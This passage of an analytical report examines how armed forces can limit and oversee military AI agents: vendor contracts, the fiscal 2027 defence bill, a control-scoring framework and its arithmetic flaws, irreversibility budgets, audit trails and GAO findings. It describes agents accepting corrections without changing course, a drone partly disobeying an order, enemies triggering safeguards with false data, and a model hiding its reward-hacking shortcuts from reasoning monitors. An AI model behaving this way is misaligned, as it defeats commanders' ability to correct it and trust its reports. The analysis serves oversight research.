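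The proposal is most convincing for clear violations and for doubtful cases that can wait. The agent would stop, explain why, and pass the matter to a named lawyer who could overrule it in writing. This would take minutes or hours, and the file would show who took responsibility. The proposal would not reliably stop a leader who appoints the lawyers, so it works better alongside limits that other institutions enforce.

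### Limits set by contract: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits by selling a model only for certain uses. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such terms. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* broadly identifies the uses at issue as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Specifically, Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said that AI could combine scattered data, much of which the government may lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

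The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either of these things, but it objected to letting a company decide and wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. The department's central point, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This concern is reasonable because a commander cannot pause an operation while a company's lawyers decide whether it counts as surveillance, and voters cannot remove the company's chief executive.

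After the talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). US forces nevertheless used Claude on the first day of the Iran war, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A military that has built a model into its systems cannot quickly remove it, which gives both sides leverage.

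OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. The company's account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), says the contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance. The contract also bars using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. It later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

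The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract is weaker than it first appears because it depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. If an update relaxed the requirement for human control, the contractual limit could relax too. However, a company that runs the model itself may notice a violation that a company with only a written promise might never hear about.

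Two courts have since disagreed about the supply chain risk designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with the company or tell contractors to stop doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

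On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its options. The ruling gives other suppliers a reason to think carefully before insisting on limits the Pentagon dislikes.

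Neither company's terms would have done much to limit how the system was used in the strait. The task force investigates one ship and its owner, which is far from mass surveillance, and no weapon acts alone. Contracts of this kind address extreme uses, not the ordinary ones that harm the freighter's owner.

### Limits set by law: the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress can set limits that a department cannot negotiate away, usually through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, one of the few bills it treats as certain to pass. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) compare the first House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027. The Senate draft is far more detailed than the House draft, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of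 force.

That draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), came from the Armed Services Committee in June. One section would require the Pentagon to issue binding security standards for agents by 15 December 2027, covering which actions agents may take, which data and systems they may reach, and when someone may change or revoke those permissions. Another would create a registry of approved agents and specify who may build, publish and modify them. These sections come closest to the limits that would have helped in the strait. But the Pentagon would write the standards itself, so lax ones might satisfy the law. Its staff had also built hundreds of thousands of agents before the committee's first deadline.

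A longer section would make it policy to maximise the use of autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" while keeping appropriate human oversight. Officials would sort each system into one of two risk levels and verify it before development and again before fielding. Operators would need a way to shut down a system that behaved illegally or in unintended ways. Each verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". New models arrive as often as every month, so someone would have to decide whether each was substantially similar to the one officials had verified.

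The section also bans three uses, unless another statute allows them:

- a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- monitoring, profiling or targeting people in the United States, or analysing information about them, in ways the Constitution does not permit
- lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment.

The second ban exempts activities that follow applicable law, so it may add little to existing limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that rival Democratic bills had more specific protections against domestic surveillance, and that the committee did not adopt a proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

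The exemptions could matter more than the bans. The oversight and verification rules largely keep the exclusions in Directive 3000.09, including the one for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". However, they exclude cyber capabilities only if officials reasonably judge them non-lethal. The non-weapon exclusion is hard to reconcile with the section's repeated references to AI capabilities in general. For example, the section would require a privacy assessment for a capability that uses data protected by the Privacy Act, which could include the police files in the strait case. A government lawyer could argue that the strait system is exempt because it is not a weapon. Congress could settle this with one sentence saying whether software that only recommends targets or suspects is covered.

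Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, added a measure requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that it would write Directive 3000.09 into law. That would effectively override Trump's order of 5 June, which also told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the Iran war. The Arms Control Association says most of the committee's AI text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

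Putting the directive into statute would make it harder to change but might not end exceptions. The current directive lets the deputy secretary waive its review process for urgent military need, and last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not specify whether such waivers would survive. Enforcement could also be weak, because the committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the administration had cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

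Outside critics wanted stronger protections. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final act.

The latest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It keeps the Senate committee's section on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes and includes requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The committee's rules on agents and human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the enacted version. Basumallik and colleagues warned in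 July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from both drafts.

### Does every limit hand speed to an adversary?

The phrase "speed wins" in Hegseth's January strategy sums up the case against limits. The argument is that if China's armed forces let their agents act immediately while American agents wait for human approval, every limit gives China an advantage.

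Limits on a system differ in how much delay they add. A fixed rule adds milliseconds, and an access limit adds none while an agent works within it. A human handover may add half an hour, which could be fatal in missile defence but hardly matters in a week-long smuggling investigation. The law can distinguish between these cases. The Senate draft, for example, exempts supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, where a crew may have only seconds.

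Some limits also save time. Suppose the task force must call the harbour before it boards any of the 100 flagged ships. At five minutes each, the calls take a little over eight hours. If they clear 18 of the 20 innocent ships and each boarding takes three hours, the patrol ships avoid 54 hours of boarding. The first boarding starts slightly later, but the search ends sooner than it would for an adversary that skips the calls and boards all 100 ships.

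An agent without limits is also a better target for deception. An enemy who plants a false message gains more if the message can cause the agent to move a satellite, open a police file and start a cyberattack than if it can only appear on an analyst's screen.

The argument from speed still holds in some cases. A cyber defender who waits an hour for permission to block an attack may lose the network, and a force that verifies every moving target will let some launchers escape. In a short war, a side willing to accept more mistakes might win before it suffered the consequences. Commanders in such cases could ask for a specific exception, such as six hours' authority for an agent to isolate infected computers on their own network. The agent could then act quickly on that task without also being allowed to search police records or attack computers abroad.

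## Measuring human control while a system runs

A commander who gives an agent six hours' authority to isolate infected computers may need to revoke it after two. Fixed permissions do not show when to do so. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring how much control people have throughout a mission and restricting the agents step by step as the measurement falls.

Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, calls this scheme the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework. Sahoo is more hopeful than Davidovic, who thinks the risk to human judgment may be impossible to mitigate. Sahoo expects human control to fail sometimes and focuses on detecting the failure early enough to restore control.

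### Six failures, six measures and one score

The framework starts from six ways people can lose control of agents and gives each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | n₁ = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning |
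| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | n₂ = (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, capped at 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs what the operator tells it | n₃ = 1 − (largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum gap) |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | n₄ = 1 − (irreversibility spent ÷ budget) |
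| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | n₅ = 1 − (time since last checkpoint ÷ maximum time) |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another's odd behaviour until people lose control of the group | n₆ = responsive and consistent agents ÷ all agents |

For the first measure, officers write typical orders before deployment and record what they mean by each. Testers surround the orders with false intelligence, and evaluators rate how far the agent's reading strays from the recorded meaning. The second measure compares what the agent does after a correction with what the officer wanted. If a commander calls off the watch on a freighter, and the agent moves the satellite but sends a patrol ship to look instead, it has absorbed the correction without ending the watch.

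The third measure uses the assessment on which the agent and operator disagree most. The fifth depends on checkpoints, where the agent summarises its beliefs and plans and the operator confirms them. The sixth counts the agents that obey a probe and are also following their last confirmed orders. The system sends each agent this probe, a small, harmless correction that should look like any other order.

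The *Control Quality Score* is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one measure can't hide a bad one on another: CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆). Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, instead use a weighted sum of ratings for how well a state understands a cyber weapon, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it. They acknowledge that a weapon with 0.60 on override and perfect marks on the other four would total 0.88, just above their threshold of 0.875 for a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian. Taking the lowest mark would give the same weapon 0.60.

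Sahoo's score determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only; irreversibility budget frozen |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Minimal | The agent may hold position and protect itself; a person must authorise each action |
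| Below 0.2 | Safe state | A preset routine, such as returning to base |

Software outside the model imposes these restrictions, for example by removing tools, so an agent cannot talk itself out of them.

The *irreversibility budget* limits how much an agent can do that people cannot undo. Each action has a score from 0, for a read-only database query, to 1, for transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon. The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must stop and ask for new authority. A group of agents also has a collective budget. A cumulative limit addresses a weakness of approving actions one at a time, since twenty harmless-looking steps can commit a force to something that no one would have approved as a whole.

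### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Sahoo chose the numbers to show how the framework's parts fit together, rather than measuring them in an experiment.

There are no problems until minute 23, when an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones accept the data as real. The commander orders more checkpoints and sends a probe to those three drones. At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls into the Restricted band, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

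At minute 33 the commander orders a partial *belief reset*. The software returns the noncompliant drone's confidence in the disputed assessments to neutral, and the drone rebuilds those assessments from approved sources. A scheduled checkpoint at minute 45 completes the recovery.

| Minute | n₁ meaning | n₂ correction | n₃ belief | n₄ budget | n₅ checkpoint | n₆ swarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
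| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

### Where the arithmetic fails

The last score does not follow from the others. By minute 28, a drone has spent 1.45 of its 5.0 units, which brings the budget measure down to 0.71. Spending only accumulates, so the measure cannot rise unless someone changes the budget, and the score cannot exceed its lowest component. The mission should therefore end at 0.71 or less, in Elevated monitoring. Commanders can replenish a budget under the framework, but no replenishment is mentioned in the scenario. Doubling the drone's budget to 10.0 would raise the measure to about 0.86, even though the drone's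 actions would be the same.

The budget also conflicts with the score it contributes to. Once a drone has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, the budget measure alone lowers the score below 0.6, and the Restricted level freezes the rest. A budget of 5.0 should allow five weapon-release authorisations before the drone has to request more, but the third would lower the measure to 0.4 and trigger the freeze. The dashboard's low-budget warning, set at 0.3, could therefore never sound. The eight drones also could not reach their collective limit of 25.0, because each would be frozen after using at most 3.0 units, for a total of no more than 24.0.

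The correction measure seems to be calculated in two different ways. At minute 28, the disobedient drone made 0.4 of the intended change, and dividing that by a target of 0.6 gives the 0.67 in the table. But the table gives the ratios for the start and minute 33 as 0.92 and 0.88, without dividing them by the target, which would have raised both to 1. If the ratio at minute 28 were also left undivided, the score would be 0.40, on the border of the Minimal level.

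Applying the division everywhere would be consistent but lenient. An agent that made only 60 per cent of every change would score 1, and so would one that turned ninety degrees when told to turn ten, because the measure is capped at 1. The dashboard's alert for this measure sounds below 0.6, so it would not have sounded at 0.67, even though a drone was disobeying an order.

The paper makes two smaller errors about the same minute. Sahoo writes that the absorbed correction pushed the score to 0.58, but that number comes from the belief gap. The swarm measure also stays at 1.0, when by definition it should be 0.875 because one drone in eight is not following its orders.

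Most of these faults are easy to fix, for example by giving the budget its own limit outside the score. But they would have real effects if a force built the system as written, and a simple simulation would probably have exposed them.

### Can software measure what people mean and believe?

Even if the arithmetic is correct, someone must be able to observe its inputs during a mission. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which sets out a method for turning policies into software checks, offers a test for which rules to enforce at run time. A rule is a strong candidate only if the software can observe the relevant event before it happens, the decision rule is definite enough, the intervention is tolerable, and a later review would come too late to help. The time since the last checkpoint easily passes this test, as do most tool calls.

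To score how well an agent understood the order "find the boats bringing arms across and stop them", the software would need a separate record of what the commander meant. If that record existed, the commander could have given it to the agent as the order. The formula averages over test orders whose meanings officers wrote down beforehand, and Sahoo doesn't explain how the formula produces a new value every few minutes during flight. An average can also hide a serious mistake. An agent that understands nineteen orders perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth, an order to abort, scores 0.95.

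Operators' beliefs are also hard to measure because reporting them takes time. If each of the five agents in the strait tracks twenty key assessments, the commander has to state a confidence level for 100 assessments. At ten seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes, and some answers will be out of date by the end. A busy officer may simply copy the agent's number, and the screen will then show no difference between their confidence levels even though the officer hasn't thought about the assessment.

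The belief measure also tracks agreement, not accuracy. At Minab, the target record classified the school as a military building and the people who relied on it believed this, so the score would have been close to perfect. An agent that had recognised the school would have lowered the score by disagreeing. The framework requires agents to flag such disagreements and show their evidence, which could have helped at Minab, but it then requires them to defer to an explicit override unless a built-in safety rule forbids it.

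Genuine disagreement could also have a much more severe effect than the scenario suggests. The scenario's opening figures imply a maximum gap of 1. If a drone is 90 per cent sure the target is real and the commander, having just called it false, puts the chance at 5 per cent, the gap is 0.85. The measure then falls to 0.15, and the drone goes into its safe state.

Corrections are easier to measure, at least in tests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted web-browsing agents partway through long tasks by adding, revising or withdrawing an instruction. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in conversations where the user's wishes change. In 627 cases, the average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more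 withdrawn or superseded information. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised scores on another test from 0.367 to 0.467.

These experiments had known right answers, which real missions usually lack. An order such as "point the satellite away from the freighter" is an exception, because ordinary software can check where the satellite points. An order such as "treat the port log as reliable" is much harder to check, because the agent may repeat it and still plan as if the log were unreliable.

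None of the six measures shows whether the operator is paying attention. An officer who clicks "confirm" without reading the summary still restores the checkpoint measure to 1. Researchers who study people working with robots and automated cars have the same difficulty. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* notes that designers lack metrics for such control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' behaviour with questionnaires, but a commander cannot fill in a questionnaire during an operation. In *Team Metrics*, van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues argue that forces need measures of coordination and readiness that cover the people as well as the drones.

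*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers an older measure that could detect one kind of inattention. It defines the human's share of responsibility as the part of the final action that remains uncertain once the automation's output is known. If an officer follows every recommendation, the output predicts the action perfectly and the officer's share is zero. The officer may have followed every recommendation because they were all good, so a low share is only a reason to look closer. The mathematics assumes that the system's statistical behaviour stays the same over time, which is hardly true of agents that learn from each seizure and change models every few months. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past event, which would suit an investigation better than a live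 display.

### Who sets the thresholds

Sahoo divides the settings among several institutions. Procurement agencies set the pass marks for interpreting orders and accepting corrections. Commanders choose the size of the budgets and the frequency of checkpoints, and national regulators set minimum standards. This division is sensible in principle, but it lets a commander whose mission is about to stall raise the score by enlarging the budget.

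Settings that look harmless also matter. In the scenario, checkpoints come every 15 minutes, and at minute 23 the checkpoint measure is 0.85. If the last checkpoint was at minute 15, the maximum time must be about 53 minutes. The measure would then drop below 0.8 nearly 11 minutes after each checkpoint. The drones would spend more than a quarter of an uneventful mission under Elevated monitoring, and officers would soon learn to ignore that level.

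A drone that lost contact would become Restricted after 21 minutes at the latest and enter its safe state after 43. This is reassuring for an armed drone but defeats the purpose of one bought to work where the enemy jams radio links. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy requirements for control, and proposes "meaningful human command" as the aim instead. But changing the term would not help a commander find out whether a drone that has lost contact is still following orders. A force that wants the drone to continue has to accept knowing less about what it is doing, and should decide beforehand for how long.

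The response levels also stay the same whatever is at stake. Nayak and colleagues raise the required score from 0.875 when the target is 85 per cent likely to be civilian to 0.98 when it is certain to be. Their well-governed hypothetical system scores 0.91, so it meets the first requirement but not the second. They use only illustrative weights and score cyber operations from public records, not live data. But the principle is sound, because a score that is good enough for photographing a river may be far too low for attacking a hospital's network.

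Sahoo also warns of "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy pushes the score below a threshold so that the safeguards disable the agents. The scenario contains a mild case, where false data accepted by three drones led to restrictions on all eight. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make them harder to exploit, but it would also make it harder for commanders to predict when the safeguards will disable their drones.

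### Functions with no common scale of harm

The eight drones do one kind of work, but the agents in the strait do several, and taking the lowest measure as the score becomes less practical as functions are added. Suppose each measure has a 5 per cent chance of falling below 0.6 at a given check, independently of the others. With six measures, the system would be Restricted at about 26 per cent of checks. With five functions of six measures each and one shared score, that would rise to about 79 per cent. Under a shared score, a late checkpoint in the logistics agent could stop the agent that warns of missiles. Giving each function its own score would avoid this, but the commander would still have thirty measures to watch.

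A deeper problem is that the budget adds up actions that have nothing in common. Someone would have to decide whether detaining the freighter's owner should use as much of the budget as deleting the company's records, and how many detentions equal one missile. The budget would also miss some harms entirely. For example, a read-only query scores 0, but if an agent searches intercepted messages for the owner's name and passes a summary to the police, no one can fully undo that.

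*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, responds directly to this part of the framework. It argues that simple addition suits a few agents under human supervision but not large fleets. In a simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, while their employer could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. When the software checked only individual orders and each agent's rate of buying, the fleet broke the shared limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared budget that counted the loss likely to remain after any refund kept every run within the limit, but allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush.

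The budget failed when its assumptions did not hold. If the event that triggered the buying also made losses harder to recover, adding up the usual charges led to a breach of the limit in 59 per cent of runs, although the accounts showed none. Military agents could easily meet the same problem, because an action that is reversible in peacetime, such as moving a patrol ship, may not be once a neighbouring navy has reacted to it.

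Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose separate budgets for losses that can't be measured in the same unit. The strait task force could set one limit for detentions and another for network intrusions, without having to convert one into the other. The budgets also refill at set intervals, and officials who approve extra risk record it as a separate exception. These rules would have made it clear whether the drones' final 0.86 came from better control or from a larger budget.

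### What survives the criticism

Sahoo reports no trial of the framework with real drones or officers, and concedes that the measures need calibration and may overload operators. The score should be tested before it is used to set how much freedom a real system gets. Two of its six inputs, intended meaning and the operator's beliefs, may be better suited to exercises, where evaluators can write down the right answers beforehand and ask officers what they think.

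The framework's main idea is still valuable. Control can weaken during a mission even if an agent passed every test beforehand, and a force can decide in advance which powers to withdraw when that happens. Commanders can also accept withdrawing powers in steps more easily than using an off switch, which would end the mission.

Limits on irreversible actions also remain useful, provided each kind of harm has its own limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that people can only compensate for with some loss, and those beyond any remedy. Better tools can make the last two kinds easier to undo, but a better model cannot. For instance, a tool could keep a police file as a draft until an officer signs it.

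Judging a correction by what changes afterwards, rather than by whether the agent acknowledges it, is probably both the simplest and the most useful part. When the harbour master confirms that the freighter was in dock, the software could give all five agents ten minutes to drop the match. If the match was still in the police file after that, ordinary code could suspend the agent's permission to write to police records until someone found out why.

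## Records, audits and the people who carry them out

To find out why a false match is still in a police file, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it did and who had allowed it to act. The officers in the strait saw only the end of this process, so most of the answer has to come from an *audit trail*, a protected record from which others can reconstruct these facts.

### The record of one decision

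Suppose the navy boards the freighter and finds only cement. Three months later, an inspector who has never met the task force asks why the ship was boarded. The table, which uses invented times, lists what the record of the boarding request would need to contain.

| Entry | Contents for the boarding request | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The commander's order, typed at 06:10, and the system's working definition of a suspect vessel | Whether the system looked for what the commander wanted |
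| Software | Model version, settings and the instructions each agent received | Whether a recent update changed the result |
| Data used | A message about a blue boat, a satellite image, last month's rifle seizure, and the source and legal authority for each | Whether the evidence supports the match and the task force could lawfully use it |
| Data set aside | The port log that places the freighter in dock, marked "out of date" | Whether there were grounds for dismissing it |
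| Tools called | Two message searches, one image search and one change to the satellite's schedule, with the results | What the system did, whatever it wrote about it |
| Agents involved | The agent that made the match and those that reused it | Where the error began |
| Permissions | Standing permission to search held data and redirect sensors, with the name of the officer who granted it | Whether someone had authorised each action |
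| Human approval | Request shown at 06:18; commander approved after 40 seconds without opening the port log | Whether the approval involved any checking |

The entry for discarded data is probably the hardest to obtain. Software logs usually list a program's actions, so they don't show which documents it ignored. Designers can solve this for the documents an agent retrieves by making it mark each one as used or set aside, with a reason. But even a perfect log of the targeting software would not have included the analyst's note about the Minab school, which was in a separate tool. The inspector therefore also needs a list of the relevant databases that the system could not reach.

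A single approval time is weak evidence that a commander checked a request, because the commander could have looked at the screen for 40 seconds while thinking about something else. Approval times are more informative across many decisions. If a commander approved 200 requests in a row, spent ten seconds on each and never opened a source, they probably did little checking.

With the model version and the original data, the inspector could also rerun the step. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single rerun proves little. But if the system requested boarding the freighter in 18 of 20 reruns, and in only 3 of 20 once the inspector marked the port log as reliable, that would be good evidence that dismissing the log led to the boarding. These reruns are possible only if someone has kept the old model. When new models arrive every month, the supplier's contract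 would have to require that.

Lack of storage space does not justify failing to keep such records. At about four bytes a token, the 20 billion tokens that Maven once used in a day would take up 80 gigabytes. A year at that rate would take about 29 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Images need more space. Finding the relevant entries is harder than storing them, so each entry needs a label that connects it to an order, an agent and a person.

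### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined such labels before agents were in wide use. Its ideas are aimed mainly at companies that run agents for customers, but they also suit armed forces.

An *agent identifier* shows that an agent took part in an interaction, and can point to one particular agent. It can also link to an *agent card*, which lists the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. In the strait, the satellite unit could use the identifier to see which agent had asked for the pictures and who was responsible for it. The staff could trace a bad summary to the lieutenant's forgotten agent, even after the lieutenant had moved to a new post.

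*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the organisation running an agent and the providers of its tools could keep logs. An inspector could then compare the two. If the agents' log records one change to the satellite's schedule and the satellite unit's log records three, something is missing. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen but doesn't require anyone to store a log, so a force could have excellent alerts and still be unable to reconstruct a decision afterwards.

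Agents that create other agents are harder to track. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a way to tell when an agent had created another. Logs from ECHOTRIBBLE's copies of itself might arrive late or never.

Detailed logs also threaten privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could use them for unjustified surveillance. A complete log for the strait would hold intercepted messages, company records and a police file in one place, a mixture the law tries to prevent. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how many records each reader can see and in how much detail. An inspector might at first see only which sources an agent used and under what authority, and have to give a reason for opening the messages.

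Commercial practice falls well short of these proposals. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, while six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a limit.

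Identification was also weak. Seven agents published stable details that let a website recognise them, while six used identifiers like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, using the HTTP Message Signatures standard, so that a website could verify where they came from. The satellite unit would need something similar to be sure which agent had asked for its pictures.

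Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. Military versions may keep better records, but the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to add what a supplier left out. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A force could put ordinary code at that connection to record every call.

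Agents could eventually leave better records than people do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to document their activities automatically, although they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. No human analyst records every document they open and dismiss, so a well-designed agent could give the inspector a fuller record than the older version of the strait operation would have.

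### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer or act. A model produces this text in the same way as any other text, and training can change what the model writes without making the same change to what it does. Inspectors are tempted to rely on the text because it reads like a witness statement.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

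*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to such cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating increased by 26 per cent. An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

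In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and even at its end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning is therefore still a useful source of leads. However, an inspector cannot tell from the text alone whether a model's training included such a penalty, and would have to ask the supplier.

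A model can also state its reasoning openly and still be wrong, as in the Mythos 5 incident, and models that suspect a test may write with their evaluators in mind. Suppose the agent in the strait writes that it dismissed the port log because the log was too old. The inspector can ask the harbour master how often staff update the log, and can check the tool record to see whether the agent ever looked up the log's date or was only guessing.

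### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A central AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

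Officials told GAO in February that the department had reported 378 *use cases*, specific situations in which it uses AI. They thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The count of use cases is hard to compare with the half a million agents on GenAI.mil, because one use case could cover thousands of agents. Even a complete list of use cases would not show the commander in the strait which agent had summarised a message.

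Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist, and that officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

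The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its organisations are supposed to share problems and solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, officials from four organisations ran into problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it built its oversight structure. The council is meeting again, but GAO warned that it could lapse because it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

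GAO also surveyed ten organisations in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

| Subject | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in official guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in official guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output | Seven expected it; three did not know |
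| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements that matched the department's Responsible AI principles | Four said their case had none |

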